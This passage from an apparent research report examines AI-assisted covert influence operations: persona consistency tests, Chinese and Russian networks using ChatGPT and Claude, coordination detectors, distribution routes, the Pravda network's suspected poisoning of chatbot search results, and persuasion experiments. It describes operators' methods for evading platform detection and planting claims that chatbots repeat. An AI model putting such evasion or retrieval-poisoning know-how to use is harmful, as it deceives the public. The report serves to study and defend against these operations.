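The median score was between 4.1 and 4.3, and no model refused to write a reply. The choice of model accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in fidelity, and the choice of persona mattered more. When the judge saw the whole discussion instead of the reply alone, scores for the empathetic moderate arguing with a commenter rose by almost half a point, while scores for a sarcastic right-winger fell by about as much. Arguing also made the far-left and far-right personas more extreme. Depending on the model, the judge rated 42–64% of their replies to original posts as extreme, compared with 69–85% of their replies to commenters.

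The judge was one of the four models being tested, which might have biased the results, but it gave its own replies the lowest average scores. No human read any of the replies, which is a more serious problem. The judge also had the persona's description in front of it, so the scores show that the models followed instructions, but not that a reader would believe the persona was a real person. Each reply was short and stood alone, so the test doesn't show whether a model could keep details such as the persona's job or children's names consistent over six months.

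Still, the experiment makes it likely that an operator can keep dozens of political voices distinct without a writer for each. The MEK operators who impersonated a real activist went further and had Claude copy the activist's writing style from about 8,400 Telegram posts, according to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026*. AI made the imitation much easier, but the impersonation relied on trust the activist had already earned.

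Olejnik also argues that consistency could expose a network, because real people's style and opinions vary more from one conversation to the next. Defenders could look for accounts that never vary. The hypothesis is sensible, but the study didn't measure how much real users vary, and many genuine partisans also repeat themselves.

### Two Chinese networks that few people noticed

Some operators also ask AI how to keep their accounts running. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign it named "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators probably worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans on X and posted comments and cartoons that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States,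 including students, mothers and clerks, and encouraged a former Chinese police officer living there to talk about the country's "dark side".

The operators used ChatGPT to write and polish work reports about running accounts. The reports called for believable, long-lasting personas and discussed how platforms detect fake ones. One report, entirely about Facebook, recommended giving personas ordinary daily lives, keeping backup accounts and managing accounts separately so that Facebook wouldn't connect them. The operators also asked for code to automate logging in to several platforms. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had meaningfully spread beyond its own activity.

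A second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", criticised American trade and technology policy. One of its users called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. Accounts in the same network on X falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI put this campaign in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale. The accounts OpenAI checked were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X had apparently suspended all of them on its own initiative.

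These accounts had the weaknesses that the Data Center Bandwagon reports warned about, but the two campaigns may have had different operators. OpenAI published no ages or follower counts for the Data Center Bandwagon accounts, so it's possible that the advice helped them survive, although it evidently didn't bring them an audience.

OpenAI has a stake here because it wants more data centres and was itself a target, but its low estimate of the campaigns' reach runs against that interest. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) also quotes Linvill, whose team at Clemson had looked for coordinated Chinese activity and hadn't "found much".

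### An institute built from other people's scholarship

A front organisation can make up for a lack of followers by looking authoritative. The International Burke Institute (IBI) called itself an "expert community" and gave a street address in Israel. Its website, registered in February 2025, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. It published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia, and polemical reports on France, Germany and the European Union. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* reported that people in Russia had used ChatGPT to promote the IBI.

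OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to IBI's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. IBI took an article on the China–Pakistan Economic Corridor by an emeritus professor at Bradford and put a Nottingham professor's name on it. It also credited a paper on migration to an Australian professor of food chemistry, though this may have been a mix-up, since one of the paper's real authors has a similar name.

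ChatGPT wrote posts promoting the articles and the index on five platforms, and replies to Substack users that typically asked them to follow IBI. It also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels, but it didn't write the articles or the index. AI added little to the institute's credibility, because most of that came from copying, a method PeaceData's operators had also used in 2020. A model could have written 34 plausible papers, but real scholarship already contained the data and specialist knowledge. However, a simple text search exposes copied articles, unlike DCWeekly's rewritten ones.

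The operators might have benefited from using AI more. They told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian, but they produced the website's text in other ways. One article mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition", apparently because translation software had failed to recognise the Russian word for "traffic light". A Telegram channel posing as American promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". A language model would have caught both errors. On the other hand, OpenAI discovered the institute by investigating the posts that ChatGPT had written for it.

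Typical posts got few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, although OpenAI couldn't establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

The Emirati operation that compiled files on European politicians used AI more heavily to build its fronts. It set up a non-governmental organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human rights reports written for the state. Its operator also used the name of a real Sudanese human rights group and had Claude write testimony for two people to give at the United Nations, with instructions that neither speech should mention the Emirates. Anthropic couldn't confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. AI wrote the documents, but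 the names that made them credible belonged to real people and organisations, as at IBI. The operation also had roughly 300 influencer accounts, and an internal report described their apparent independence as its "greatest strategic asset".

### From single posts to coordinated behaviour

Investigators could once catch many fake accounts through copied text, bad grammar or a stolen photograph. AI removes much of that evidence, so investigators increasingly look at how groups of accounts behave. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) distinguishes between judging an account by its profile and history, judging the content it posts, and searching the network for signs of a whole campaign. It also warns that detectors often fail on new data as fake personas evolve.

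The network approach assumes that people who act independently will differ from one another. An account can look normal by itself and still share an improbable number of habits with 50 others, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) points out. To avoid flagging everyone who shares a popular video, analysts give rare actions more weight. A common formula is

weight = log(N/n)

where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that did the thing in question. Using logarithms to base 10, a link that 100,000 out of a million accounts shared has a weight of 1. A link that only ten of them shared has a weight of 5, so two accounts that both posted it are much more likely to be connected.

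AI can weaken these signals too. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected more than a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, during a period that included the 2025 war between Iran and Israel. They then inserted campaigns written by a language model, so they knew which messages a detector should find. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed when the campaign reworded its messages, left out links or spread out its posts. Detectors that compared the meaning of messages worked better, and found loud campaigns even across languages, but they missed quiet ones.

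It also raised false alarms, and more often for some political perspectives than others. Timing is an unreliable sign of coordination on Telegram because ordinary channels copy each other quickly, and one in ten forwards in the data came within about two minutes of the original post. Elsewhere, memes and viral trends can make unconnected people behave alike, as *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes. A platform that acts on similarity alone will therefore penalise some real communities.

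Another method is to watch how accounts change. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, turned each Twitter account's history into a string of symbols for actions, such as posting or replying, and for content, such as links or images. They cut the string into short segments and compared each one with everything before it:

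distance = 1 − cos(v₁, v₂)

Here *v₁* and *v₂* are the symbol counts for the two pieces being compared. The distance is 0 if both have the same mix of symbols and 1 if they have none in common. It was usually between 0.1 and 0.3 for human accounts. Bots tended to be either more repetitive or more erratic than humans, and accounts in the same influence campaign changed in similar ways.

These results complicate Olejnik's idea of looking for accounts that are too consistent. The data included a botnet of 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts. It posted and replied much as real users do, but its mix of links, images and other content changed more than theirs. An account can keep the same opinions and tone while varying its mix of content, so a detector may need to measure both. All the data come from before Twitter became X in 2023, so newer networks may behave differently. Some campaigns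 were also hard to separate from ordinary users, particularly those that employed real people.

Defenders also use language models. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes FraudSquad, a system for finding fake reviews that combines a model's analysis of the text with a map of who reviewed what. It can pick out accounts that post at the same times and use similar AI-generated phrasing.

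Investigators often connect fake accounts through details that AI doesn't supply and that better writing wouldn't hide. LKM put its fake newsrooms on shared hosting and created most of its commenting accounts in June and July 2025. In the Tech and Tariffs case, accounts that seemed to belong to separate campaigns quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other.

### Coming back after a takedown

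AI makes it faster to rebuild an operation's text and images after a ban. An operator can generate new biographies, faces and articles within hours, and buy new phone verifications for a few cents each. Olejnik found that persona descriptions work about equally well in different models. If that holds, the operator can also move the same characters to another company's model or to one on their own computer.

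People banned by AI companies can open new accounts, as they can on social media platforms. According to Anthropic, the person in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and the Iranian state-aligned users registered theirs with foreign phone numbers. Vendors also sell verifications for OpenAI accounts, according to COTSI. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a likely Russian operation had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier disruption.

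Companies can catch some of the users who return by sharing what they know. After OpenAI passed on a tip about a returning user, Anthropic found the Kenyan operator who wrote tweets in batches of 50. But this works only between companies that investigate misuse and talk to each other.

Some operators prepare for losses by keeping accounts in reserve. The Malaysian network of about 1,000 accounts, for instance, had software that made each account look established before using it. Reserve accounts can quickly replace lost ones, but not their followers. An operation like Tech and Tariffs, whose accounts had hardly any followers, loses almost nothing when X suspends them. IBI's operators would lose much more if Telegram removed their channels, and OpenAI's ban left those channels in place.

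## Getting content in front of real people

In an interview published by Michigan Public (2024), Ben Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, called distribution the main problem that AI didn't solve for influence operations. He said AI helped operators produce more and translate better, but they still needed "distribution systems" to put the results in front of people credibly. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) likewise reported that the company's services hadn't significantly increased the audience of any operation it had stopped.

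Operators have six main ways to reach an audience. Five are older than generative AI, and each of these depends on something a language model can't supply.

| Route | What the operator needs besides content | What AI can add |
|---|---|---|
| Their own accounts | Followers, or luck with a platform's recommendations | More posts and replies |
| Adverts | Money, and an account that passes the platform's checks | Many versions of one advert |
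| Influencers | Money or shared opinions | Approach messages and scripts |
| Articles placed in real outlets | An editor who accepts them | Clean copy and a believable author |
| State media | A broadcaster or news agency | Faster scripts and translations |
| Chatbots | Web pages that a chatbot's search tool will find | The chatbot passes on the claim |

Advertising is the most direct route, since the operator pays for views. A recent romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, bought social media adverts aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. OpenAI thinks the adverts were a key reason that people responded. Influence operations also buy reach. The Iranian command room in Mashhad paid for campaigns on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, according to Anthropic.

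An operator who pays an influencer reaches an audience that already trusts that influencer. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that Russia secretly paid prominent right-leaning American influencers in 2024.

### One prompt, six accounts

OpenAI uses the name "Fish Food" for an operation linked to the Russian Telegram network Rybar. Six of the operation's tweets, generated from a single prompt and posted by different X accounts, got from 57 to over 150,000 views, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the accounts.

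The account with the most views had about 725 times as many followers as the one with the fewest views, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. It got one view for every four followers, compared with one for every 15 for the smaller account, perhaps because its followers were more active or because X recommended its posts to people who didn't follow it.

OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than AI authorship. But the batch included no human-written tweets, so it can't show whether AI text gets more or fewer views than human text would from the same account.

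Six posts are also too few to separate the effect of follower count from that of related factors, such as an account's age, its connections to other large accounts and the time of day it posts. View counts are a loose measure because a view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen, and operators can fake views. On the Malaysian election platform, for example, Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views of the prime minister's account.

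The same accounts seem to have also posted material that ChatGPT didn't write, which may allow a better comparison. Investigators could compare each account's AI-written posts with its other posts. The audience would be roughly the same for both, so the effect of the text would be easier to see.

On Telegram, the operators used one batch of text to imitate a conversation. Four channels posted comments that the same user had generated, and two of the posts quoted the other two. OpenAI doesn't know how the text got from ChatGPT to any of these accounts.

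The same user also asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell. These included running X and Telegram accounts, placing paid articles in French-language media and supplying a network of amplifiers. Another request concerned an election interference team, apparently in Africa, with local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that any of this happened on the ground, but the list shows that Rybar was largely offering access to audiences.

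### Articles in real news outlets

Two other operations in the same OpenAI report had almost no following of their own, yet both got articles into established outlets. OpenAI rated both at the low end of Category Four on the Breakout Scale, above Rybar's network.

The user behind the "No Bell" operation, who was probably in Russia, wrote about politics in sub-Saharan Africa. (The name comes from an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user said the article was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team.) Its Facebook pages posed as African news outlets. One had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it, and three newer ones had almost none.

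Its articles did better. Many carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a political analyst with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name, including one in South Africa's *Sunday Independent*, but no trace of the doctorate. Godsin's photograph matched one of a law student in Saint Petersburg.

The "Trolling Stone" operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its instructions called for each fake account to post 20 times a day, but most of the comments appeared under the operation's own articles, where few outsiders would see them. The main exception was a group of accounts that replied to *Rolling Stone* Argentina's posts about music with complaints about its coverage of Rudnev. Real people saw these comments, and one replied "eh????". The operation's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten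 reactions. OpenAI couldn't establish how the operation's articles got into regional Argentine news outlets.

An Iranian operation used the same route more systematically. In October 2026, OpenAI reported on "Bogus Bylines", whose operators used ChatGPT to create seven fake journalists and write their articles. Twelve online outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles, according to Radio Farda's Persian-language report *گزارش اوپن‌ای‌آی از شبکه‌ای با منشأ ایران*. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes them as small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The operators posted more after the war between the United States and Iran began in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

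Articles placed in publications are a partial exception to Nimmo's rule that AI doesn't help with distribution. An editor has to accept the article, so better writing can directly help it gain readers. Darren Linvill of Clemson University said the Iranian articles read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish them.

But the route also worked before AI. Brandt notes that in 2016 Russia used an invented author to place articles on several real alternative news sites. Some outlets may also be easy to convince. A Ghanaian news site published one of the No Bell articles with a garbled sentence, left by someone who had removed the dashes, apparently to hide that AI had written it. Fluent English may not be why the site accepted the article. AI does clearly let one person supply dozens of articles under several names.

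Other operators recruit outsiders as well as using outside outlets. Dark Clark, the Russian operation that OpenAI rated Category Five, ran a supposed research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk reports that it recruited local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and that much of what it published was their own work rather than AI text.

### State media

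Operators who work for a state broadcaster can publish without persuading an outside editor. The four Claude accounts that Anthropic traced to Russian state media (GTG-24015) supplied newsrooms that already had channels and audiences. One belonged to a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who turned Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the news agency RIA Novosti, and other pro-Kremlin publications then repeated them. A reader who found the same story in several outlets could think they had confirmed it independently. The same user also spread false claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election.

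Across its nine cases, Anthropic found that content reached the most real people when state media distributed it over FM, satellite and shortwave radio and global television. One example is the operation behind Radio Lengo Songo in the Central African Republic.

This finding is solid evidence that the operators had somewhere to publish their material, but it gives little indication of how many people noticed it. Anthropic gives no listener or viewer numbers, and it can't tell how much of the Russian outlets' total output passed through Claude. The smallest result it matched was a Telegram post with roughly 2,000 views. It also matched text that went out in a live broadcast, which may have reached far more people or may have been on screen for a few seconds.

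### Why borrowed audiences beat volume

An account or outlet with many followers can get the same number of views with far fewer posts. The least successful account in Fish Food, at 57 views per post, would need about 2,600 posts to get 150,000 views. At Trolling Stone's quota of 20 posts a day, that would take one account more than four months, and the same few followers would see most of the posts.

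LKM, the French advertising agency, had the opposite problem to Rybar, publishing thousands of articles that few people read. Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for fake whistleblower videos, got 55.8 million views with just five false stories about France between December 2024 and March 2025. That figure comes from *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals*, a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online.

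The volume of sharing did matter in the French case. The five stories appeared in 38,877 social media posts. The operation's only story about France in the previous four months appeared in 938 posts, which got 845,000 views. Views per post rose from about 900 to about 1,400, so most of the increase in views came from more accounts posting, or the same accounts posting more often. NewsGuard's totals don't separate paid or fake accounts from real people who shared the stories.

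Producing more items can still help if each one has a chance of being shared by somebody famous. In February 2025, Operation Overload released a fake E! News report claiming that the US aid agency USAID had paid Hollywood stars to visit Kyiv. The report reached 31 million views after Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. shared it. Maitland and Sadeghi argue in *Russia's Latest Target* that one success like this justifies making 99 fakes that everybody ignores.

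AI helps here by reducing the effort an operator spends on the 99 fakes that fail. But the one that succeeded spread as widely as it did because of Musk's and Trump's followers. A more convincing fake might not have helped much, since both men already had reasons to dislike USAID.

### The Talarico video

In October 2026 a Storm-1516 video targeting James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, reached people through social media and then through chatbots. It appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began. In it, a man speaking to the camera claimed to be a former pupil of Talarico's and falsely accused him of sexual abuse.

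Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, said the man in the video was probably AI-generated. The operators used the name and photograph of a real person, who told Lead Stories that it wasn't him (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026).

*Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, a newsletter article (Shalev, 2026), gives the most detailed account of how the video spread. The operators created the X account in September and waited a month before posting. Fifteen bots then shared the video at once, and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up. If this is right, the operators needed their own accounts only to get the video noticed.

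According to Brandt, more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account. *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico* (Shalev, 2026) gives a later total of more than 1.3 million. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reported that copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares.

The network analysis company Graphika attributed the video to Storm-1516. Linvill thought Storm-1516 was probably responsible, because accounts that shared the video had shared the operation's earlier material. In 2024, Storm-1516 had made a very similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president. It probably also made an October video about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, which Farid called a "fairly low-tech fake". That month, Senator Mark Warner and Representative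 Jim Himes, Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, said Russia was running an online campaign against candidates for Congress, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026).

The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked several chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, as did AI Overview, the summary Google shows above its search results. The sources AI Overview cited didn't mention the claim. In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterm elections.

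Brandt sees chatbots as a new route to an audience, because they present the claim as an answer rather than as a stranger's post. The claim may also reach people who have seen the video, doubt it, and ask a chatbot to check. It isn't clear that Storm-1516 intended this, and Brandt thinks the operation may have benefited by accident.

### How planted claims get into chatbot answers

A chatbot can pick up a false claim in training or when it searches the web. Developers train models on enormous collections of text, much of it from websites. If a claim appears there often enough, the model may learn it and repeat it without searching the web. Reaching users this way takes months because the developer must first train and release a new model. The effect may not last, since such behaviour can change as developers update their models and improve their safeguards (University of Technology Sydney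 [UTS], 2025).

Search is much faster. When a user asks about recent news, the chatbot usually sends a query to a search engine, reads some of the results and summarises them. An operator can therefore influence an answer within hours by publishing a page that matches the question. The Talarico claim almost certainly spread this way, since it was less than a day old.

A false page is most likely to reach readers when reliable information on its topic is scarce, which researchers call a *data void*. Breaking news creates a void because journalists need time to check a new claim, while the person who invented it can publish at once. Voids on obscure topics last longer, since journalists may never debunk a minor rumour. The problem predates chatbots. In the previous decade, search engines returned Kremlin propaganda on topics that reputable outlets had hardly covered.

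Operators can also make a single claim appear to come from several sources. In 2024, according to Lawfare, chatbots repeated stories from the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post" without flagging them as Russian propaganda sites. NewsGuard had already publicly identified 167 such imitation local news sites, so this information was in principle available to the chatbots.

### Is Pravda feeding the chatbots?

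The largest suspected attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat. It had about 150 websites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network copies its stories from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

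Hardly anyone seems to read the sites. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, suggested that the network was aimed at AI models instead of people and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

NewsGuard tested the idea the following month by asking ten chatbots about 15 false stories that Pravda sites had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). NewsGuard concluded that Pravda was deliberately getting its claims into the material that chatbots retrieve. An earlier NewsGuard audit, which used 570 prompts about Storm-1516's stories, had found a similar rate of 31.75%.

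Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disagreed. They objected that NewsGuard hadn't published all its prompts or its rules for scoring answers. They also wrote that it had used obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and had mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

On 22 April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from both Manchester and Bern. They asked each question four times in each city because chatbots' answers vary, and collected 416 answers in total. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four (1%) used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

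| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material | 15 false stories spread by Pravda | 13 questions, five of them adapted from NewsGuard |
| Answers that supported a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers that cited Pravda | Not the main measure | 8% |
| Conclusion | Pravda deliberately feeds chatbots | Chatbots cite Pravda where better sources are missing |

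The choice of questions doesn't fully explain the difference between 33% and 5%. The five questions adapted from NewsGuard produced 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 false answers had come from them, their false-answer rate would have been only 13%. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as which chatbots each team tested, how they worded the other questions and what they counted as repeating a claim. Gemini, for example, supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers.

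To choose between the two explanations, Alyukov and colleagues compared three kinds of question. If Pravda had successfully groomed the models, they reasoned, its links should turn up for all kinds of topics. If data voids were responsible, the links should appear only where other sources were scarce. The results fit the data void explanation:

| Kind of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
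|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major outlets had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Adapted from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims found in Pravda articles | 160 | 20 (13%) |

This is good evidence about when Pravda links appear, but weaker evidence against grooming, because links only show what a chatbot found by searching. A model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without a link. At least 17 of the 21 false answers didn't rely on a Pravda link, so we can't tell from this test where those claims came from. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help to find out.

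NewsGuard's evidence has a similar gap. The 33% figure shows that chatbots repeated claims that Pravda had also published, but not that Pravda caused the answers. Pravda copies its stories from elsewhere, so the chatbots may have found them on a Russian state news site or in an influencer's post.

The two explanations are also compatible. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, writes that hostile states may be filling data voids deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues think this is unlikely for Pravda, because it copies everything instead of concentrating on neglected topics. But a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many obscure gaps without targeting them, and automatic translation makes the extra articles almost free to produce.

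The aim of Pravda's operators remains unclear. The tiny readership suggests that they weren't writing for human visitors. It would also make sense if they were paid by the article and nobody checked who read them. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard audit, still argues that the aim was to reach the models.

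### What newer tests found

The chatbots in both 2025 tests are now out of date, and the Pravda network has grown to nearly 300 sites, according to Decode39's *Claude’s propaganda blind spot and the fake Meloni quotes*. In a 2026 NewsGuard test described there, Claude repeated a false claim, attributed to Human Rights Watch, that 450 Ukrainians were dying every month while crossing the Tisza River into Hungary to avoid conscription. Eleven Pravda sites had carried the claim, but Ukrainian officials had reported 70 deaths at all of the country's borders in four years. Claude also repeated an invented report, supposedly from the French magazine *Le Point*, that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers had deserted in France.

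The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, got much better results between February and August 2026 when it asked popular chatbots about well-known American election falsehoods, such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. Ahmed, one of the researchers, reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back. But most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

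The two sets of results fit the data void explanation. Journalists and officials have debunked the voting machine story many times, so a chatbot that searches for it will find plenty of corrections. It will find far fewer about deaths on the Tisza. The Talarico video was a third kind of case, in which a prominent topic had a data void for about a day. But the tests used different chatbots and methods, so they can't show how much of the difference in results is due to the topics.

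None of these audits measures how many people receive a false answer. That number depends on three things:

people misled = people who ask × chance that the chatbot finds the planted claim × chance that it presents the claim as true

In the data from Alyukov and colleagues, the last two chances were about 8% and 12% for Pravda links, or about 1% combined. If 100,000 people asked such questions, about 1,000 would get a false answer backed by a Pravda link, though they might not believe it. The number who ask may be close to zero for something as obscure as a laboratory in Armenia. It could be much higher for a Senate candidate in the middle of an election, when hundreds of thousands of people have just seen a video about him. Google and Microsoft could count the questions about Talarico that their chatbots answered that day, but outsiders can't.

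## Changing minds

A planted claim can reach a real person and still achieve nothing. The person may scroll past it, disbelieve it, or believe it and forget it by the following month. A simple sum connects an operation's reach to its effect:

people moved = real people exposed × share who pay attention × average effect × share of the effect that lasts

The average effect is the rise in the share of attentive people who hold the view the operator wants. If 40% of them would have agreed anyway and 45% agree after reading, the effect is five percentage points. The values in the table are illustrative.

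| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Real people exposed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who pay attention | 2% | 30% |
| Average effect | 1 point | 10 points |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 10% | 40% |
| People moved | 20 | 12,000 |

Both columns start with the same million people, but the results differ by a factor of 600. Because the percentages are multiplied together, any low value lowers the final result. Even with the high percentages, an operation that reaches 60 outsiders persuades less than one person.

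Most experiments on AI and persuasion measure only the average effect. Researchers pay people to read or chat, which pushes exposure and attention close to 100%. Some also contact participants again later to see how much of the effect has lasted.

### Propaganda articles and tailored messages

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison of AI propaganda with real propaganda, made in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. The study used six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian. GPT-3, an early language model, wrote three new articles on each article's topic.

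The researchers then surveyed 8,221 American adults. Among people who hadn't read an article on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propagandists' main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original article and 43.5% of those who read one by GPT-3. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles failed to make the intended point. Without those two, agreement was 45.6%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result for the originals.

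The experiment uses the work of human propagandists as its baseline, so it measures the uplift from AI. It found no uplift in persuasiveness, though AI did save labour. Wack and colleagues got a similar result with real articles from DCWeekly, which were about as persuasive after the site switched to AI as before.

GPT-3's articles beat the original articles in one comparison, by 52.7% to 47.4%. A fluent English speaker had improved the prompts, and the researchers counted only the best of GPT-3's three articles on each topic. They used the survey results to pick the best articles, so some may have scored highest by chance. An operator would have to guess which article would work, or pay for a survey to find out.

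A rise of about 20 points is large, but many of the claims were obscure, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. A reader who has never heard of this has little reason to doubt it. People's opinions on familiar policies are probably harder to change.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 information about each participant and had it write a political message for that person on the spot. The tailored messages were persuasive, but no more so than generic ones, although many people had expected tailoring to make AI more persuasive. This result is discouraging for operators who compile profiles of their audience, but the experiment tested only the wording of messages, and a profile can also help an operator decide whom to approach.

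### What makes a conversation persuasive

The largest study of conversation is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which later appeared in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The study reports effects as average movement on that scale, so a ten-point effect doesn't mean ten people in a hundred changed sides.

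| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one thought to be the same size | 3.5 points |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| Having a second model choose the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
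| Personalising the argument | 0.4 points |

The written messages shifted people's views by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. Personalisation added no more than one point, whichever method the researchers used.

Telling models to use facts worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to the participant's moral values. Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But the claims also became less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, a co-author, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that anyone who needs a million facts will eventually "run out of good ones".

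The false claims seem to be a side effect of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, and it was no more persuasive than when it had the ordinary instruction to use facts. So an operator gains little from lying deliberately, but doesn't seem to lose anything either.

The most worrying result for defenders concerns small models. The persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, small enough to run on a good laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9 when a second model chose its replies, making it roughly as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI doesn't offer for download. To avoid being seen by AI companies, an operator would have to train an open-weight model to choose the replies, and it might not choose as well. The researchers trained theirs on more than 56,000 conversations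 with people who had reported their opinions. The targets of an influence operation don't fill in questionnaires, but an operator could pay survey participants, as the researchers did.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interactive nor personalised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two results on conversation may be compatible, because a three-point advantage is easy to miss without a very large sample.

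### Voters and candidates

Opinions about well-known politicians change less. In a *Nature* study, Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate before three national elections. About 2,300 Americans took part in late summer 2024. According to Science News, supporters of Kamala Harris moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards Donald Trump after about six minutes with a pro-Trump chatbot. Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. The effects were weaker but still detectable a month later, and the chats seldom changed how people planned to vote.

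In 2025, chatbots tested with the same design on 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles moved people about 10 points towards the candidate they liked less. Most Americans had probably settled on a view of Trump years earlier, which would explain much of the difference from the American result. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

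### Newer models, adverts and expert persuaders

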